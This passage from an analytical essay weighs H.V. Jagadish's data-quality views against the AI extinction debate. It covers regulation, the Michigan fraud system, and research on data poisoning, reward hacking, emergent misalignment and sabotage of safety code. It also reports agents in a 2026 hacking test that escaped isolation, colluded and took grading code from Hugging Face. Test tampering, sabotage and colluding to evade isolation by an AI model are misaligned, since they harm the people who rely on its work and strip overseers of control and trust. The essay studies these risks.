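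Crandall would have learned nothing from a label, though it might have helped the travel agents. Michigan's officials also had early evidence of problems with their system. Judges who heard claimants' appeals criticized it repeatedly, and Gilman writes that by 2014 there had been more than enough cases to alert the agency. The agency kept using the system until 2015. Meanwhile, the penalties it collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year.

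Jagadish has since emphasized institutions more. He partly answers the objection when he says they must make doing right "the default, not a heroic extra effort," because a default does not depend on each engineer's conscience. The methods he lists are mostly tools and training, though, and he told MIDAS that rigor becomes standard "if you train enough people." Training helps researchers who want to do well and don't know how, but it would not have changed Crandall's incentives.

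His comments on data equity address the problem more directly. He led a $2.5 million project, funded by the National Science Foundation, on finding and countering inequities in how people collect data and build and use models. He said it aimed to understand "how data and algorithms shape power," which goes beyond making sure that every group appears in the data. Russell's problem was also one of power. The state had, or could have obtained, correct records about him, but it could take his money without explanation, and he had no way to hold it accountable.

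### The pollution comparison

In the feature, Jagadish compared algorithms and AI to early industry. The industrial revolution brought terrible pollution, people realized they had to control it, and technical work then reduced the harm while keeping most of the benefit. He expected AI to follow the same course, saying that "over the next several years, we'll adopt best practices." This resembles the later view of AI as a normal technology, to which societies adapt as they did to earlier ones.

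Jagadish did not mention the laws that brought about much of the reduction in pollution. Britain's Alkali Act of 1863 required soda factories to capture 95% of their hydrochloric acid gas, and inspectors checked that they did. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars, and manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters widely a few years later. Engineers supplied the technology, as his account suggests, but a factory owner who paid for clean air while competitors did not would have been at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore supports regulation more than waiting for good practice to spread, and it suggests that the wait would be much longer than several years.

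By late 2026, some disclosure and audit requirements existed, but many of the most relevant had not yet taken effect. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. This requirement is close to the fairness part of Jagadish's label.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, replacing it with a narrower one on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the attorney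 general, and asked for at least another twelve months (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and most of its rules took effect in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), who considers the act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time.

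Even when fully in force, these laws might not cover a system like Michigan's. California's rules apply to businesses, not state agencies, and the European act's definition of AI may exclude software that only follows rules written by people, as Michigan's did. Colorado's law provides for "meaningful human review" of some decisions, but how much that protects people will depend on what the reviewer sees, which in a case like the roofer's would need to include the weekly payroll.

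## Generative AI and the extinction debate, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Michigan's fraud software, which followed rules that people had written, a large language model gets its behavior from training, and its makers cannot fully predict what it will do. These AI systems are trained on large amounts of text to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some researchers began to warn that later systems could escape human control. In May 2023, hundreds of them and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

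### What Jagadish has written about generative AI

Jagadish has treated generative AI mainly as a tool that researchers need help to use well. In February 2024, he and Jing Liu, the executive director of the Michigan data institute, published an article on the subject in the Harvard Data Science Review. In *Advanced Tech (specifically AI) and the Research Enterprise*, Lynch (2024) recommended the article to university librarians and technologists as a case study of how a whole institution can plan for a new technology.

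MIDAS's *Annual Highlights* (2024) describes the institute's work as based on the article's principles. The institute argues that it is no longer adequate to leave researchers to adopt something as disruptive as generative AI on their own, and that universities should help while "preserving the validity and trustworthiness of science." It therefore ran tutorials on using generative AI to write code, search the literature and analyze data. It also began a national training program in rigor and reproducibility, which 70 researchers attended in the summer of 2024. In his signed letter in the same publication, Jagadish is cheerful about the technology. He writes of the "profound changes" AI brings to research and of making it "both innovative and trustworthy," but names no specific risks.

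His technical research has also used such models. *Chameleon* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes a system for data sets with too few examples of minority groups. The system uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to generate the missing examples, and rejects those that look unrealistic or don't fit the rest of the data. This is a new kind of data cleaning, since it adds records of people who do not exist. The generated faces could make a face classifier fairer, but they may also carry over the model's stereotypes.

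Jagadish's influence on the wider discussion has been mostly indirect. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Data Equity* (2024) came from a council that began work in 2023 as generative AI spread. He was not a member, but the council took up four kinds of equity that he, Julia Stoyanovich and Bill Howe had set out. These concern whether the data represent everyone, whether the data include the facts needed to analyze each group's situation, who has access to the data, and whether the results are fair. All four could apply to a chatbot, but none covers a system that acts against its makers' wishes.

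Jagadish does not appear to have commented publicly on human extinction or the criminal misuse of language models, though his silence does not suggest that he dismisses either. His colleague Maggie Makar, a computer scientist, argued in the University of Michigan's *AI in society* (2023) that the problem is the violence and unrest that social media algorithms already stir up, not a looming catastrophe of killer robots. On 29 October 2026, the university held a public debate called "Will AI End Humanity?" The university's *U-M AI Summit Series* lists ten panelists and moderators from medicine, law, philosophy and other fields, but not Jagadish.

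Jagadish's earlier articles attribute harm to wrong data, to overconfident conclusions drawn from data, or to institutions that act carelessly on those conclusions. In each case people misuse a passive tool. The main positions in the extinction debate differ on how far that description still fits AI.

### Bender and Hanna on distraction

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, think the danger comes from people and companies. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats. They argue that language models produce plausible strings of words without understanding them, and that talk of extinction makes the product sound more powerful than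 it is and points regulators toward imaginary scenarios. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they add that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse both overestimate the technology's power.

Their examples are close to Jagadish's. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition software had matched her old mug shot to a video, and the victim then picked her photo from a lineup, as Hill (2023) reported in the New York Times. Prosecutors later dropped the case. If a program wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and the police search a million photographs, they should expect about ten matches to innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. As in Jagadish's murder calculation, culprits are so rare that false matches outnumber them.

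Bender and Hanna disagree with Jagadish about how to respond. They encourage readers to refuse AI products and mock the claims made for them, while Jagadish's institute teaches researchers to use these products. Bender and Hanna may be right that companies profit from sounding dangerous, but whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, and a system does not need to understand anything in a human sense to break into a computer.

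### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. The last step is slow. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

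This leaves time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controls that engineers already use for unreliable software and people, such as audits, monitoring, and limiting access to what a task requires. They don't think safety depends on giving an AI system the right goals. They do worry about accidents and misuse, and recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand attacks and recover.

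They updated this position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. The three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they call for reforming institutions rather than defending the status quo.

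Of the three positions, this is the closest to Jagadish's, as his pollution comparison suggests. His article with Liu is about the slow step of adoption, which they want universities to speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan have also documented what can go wrong when researchers adopt AI methods carelessly. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they collected evidence of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Information from the test data had slipped into the training data, so the models looked more accurate than they were. Training like that of Jagadish's institute could prevent many such errors.

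The weak point of the normal-technology view is that it relies on AI being adopted slowly. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories does little to protect people from a system that causes harm before anyone has chosen to rely on it, for instance during a test.

### Christiano and Hinton on losing control

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, and Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, the technology underlying these systems. Both spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Hinton said superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it.

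Christiano worries about how training works. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the grader sometimes gives high scores to cheating, training teaches the model to cheat.

Suppose a model has to repair faulty software, and the grader checks only whether the software passes a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Tampering with the tests always succeeds, and the model does it in 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 99 honest ones and 10 dishonest ones pass. If the model then learns to copy the successful attempts in proportion, it will tamper about 9% of the time after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. This happens even though no one wanted the model to cheat and the tests contained no errors. Real training is more complicated,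 and engineers would probably notice such crude tampering, but they may miss a subtler kind.

This mechanism alone falls far short of a takeover. Christiano's forecast also requires models that pursue high scores or other goals beyond the training tasks, and that have the ability and access to defeat people who try to stop them. His three-year figure is a judgment that no experiment could establish. But if he is right about the mechanism, careful users and accurate records will not be enough, because the model is already faulty when users receive it.

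Jagadish's 2015 distinction between mistakes and lies is useful here, although he has not applied it to training. If software is scored as "repaired" when it is still broken, the score is a false record. Checking whether the record is plausible will not help, because training favored the attempt for passing that check. Jagadish advised against giving people a reason to cheat. For a model, that would mean using a grader that rewards only honest success, which is hardest to build where people cannot judge the answer themselves.

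### Poisoned and misleading training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the data-quality argument. The researchers planted harmful documents in the training data of models of different sizes to make them produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot count on good data to dilute the bad. However, the gibberish was harmless, and the result may not carry over to more complicated behavior or much larger models.

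In a medical experiment closer to ordinary use, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The resulting models were more likely to give harmful answers, yet they did as well as clean models on the standard medical tests. Comparing the answers with a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content. Both findings fit Jagadish's claim that deliberate falsehoods pass ordinary checks but may be caught by software that uses more information about the subject.

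Other experiments are harder to assign to one side. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The cause was in the data, and better data would have prevented it. But someone who inspected the code line by line would have found the same flaws in both sets of examples, and would have been unlikely to predict a change in the model's attitude to humanity.

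In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used rewards to train it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. This is direct evidence that training can produce behavior developers don't want, although the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

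They found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept cheating at the tasks. So care can help with this problem too, but it has to come from the makers, who need to know what to look for.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning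 how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

Careless use describes this better than a data problem does. OpenAI was testing systems for their ability to break into computers, and the isolation failed. No false record led the agents to Hugging Face, and no official overestimated a probability. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, similarly alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Narayanan and Kapoor's ordinary controls, such as limited access and close monitoring, might well have stopped it.

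But the controls were necessary because the agents worked together to do something nobody had asked them to do. Christiano's account of training would also lead one to expect an interest in scoring. The incident therefore counts against the idea that AI systems are only passive tools whose harm depends on how people use them. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, and about 500 of the agents on the message board did not take part in the attack.

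Three years earlier, the Michigan computer scientist Michael Wellman had raised the legal side of such a case. According to the University of Michigan, he pointed out that laws are largely designed around human action and intent, and asked who is responsible when an AI system chooses an illegal path to its goal. That question did not arise in Jagadish's examples, because an official always decided to follow the driver or take the tax refund.

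### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Bender and Hanna's claim about distraction is partly psychological, and Hoes and Gilardi tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants worried more about immediate risks than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read.

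This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns at once. It is weaker evidence about the people Bender and Hanna had most in mind. A reader can worry about both without giving anything up, but a legislative committee with time for 20 hearings a year that spends five on extinction has 15 left for everything else, unless interest in the subject leads it to hold more. Research funding is similarly limited. According to MIDAS, Microsoft gave the Michigan data institute resources worth over half a million dollars for research on ethical AI. A project on unfair benefit decisions would compete for those resources with one on runaway agents.

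How much the two compete also depends on the measure. Independent testing before release could uncover a high rate of false accusations or a tendency to cheat, and a duty to report incidents would have helped in the Michigan fraud case and after the Hugging Face attack. Other measures serve only one purpose. A yearly bias audit of hiring software will not show whether an agent can escape its test environment, and better isolation would not have helped Porcha Woodruff.
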